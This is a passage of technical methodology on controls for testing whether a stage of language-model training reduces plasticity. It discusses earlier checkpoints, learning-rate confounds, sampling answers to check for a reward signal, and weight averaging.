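The closest practical substitute for training from scratch is to start from the model as it was just before the stage suspected of reducing plasticity. Tiwari and colleagues used this control when they trained a model on HoVer-hard without first training it on mathematics and physics. Comparing the later model with the earlier one would not reveal whether pretraining had already made the earlier model hard to train.

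Running the same short finetuning from several checkpoints shows when the damage began, as in Aphale and Liu's experiment. However, checkpoints from the middle of a training run can differ in more than the amount of data. Springer and colleagues point out that the learning rate was still higher when OLMo's earlier checkpoints were saved. In their smaller experiments, they lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every pretraining run. Someone with access to the original data can do the same for each checkpoint by briefly continuing pretraining, and should then tune the finetuning learning rate separately for each.

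Sampling 16 answers to each of 200 new questions before these runs would show whether there is any reward to learn from. This takes 3,200 answers, about as many as 12 steps of training at 256 per step. If hardly any question gets both right and wrong answers, a flat curve will be weak evidence about plasticity. Easier questions or a better prompt can produce some right answers, but both checkpoints should then get the same questions and prompt. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists entropy, held-out loss and pass@k among the measures for choosing a checkpoint.

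The supervised test suggested above for the model that collapsed after mathematics also works here. If the later model learns correct answers as quickly as the earlier one but stalls in reinforcement learning, the problem is probably the answers it samples.

Another control that takes little compute is to average the weights of the two models, as in Liu and colleagues' repair, and finetune the result. When a developer has released only the final model and its base version, the base version can serve as the earlier checkpoint, but the comparison then measures the combined effect of everything the developer did between the two releases.
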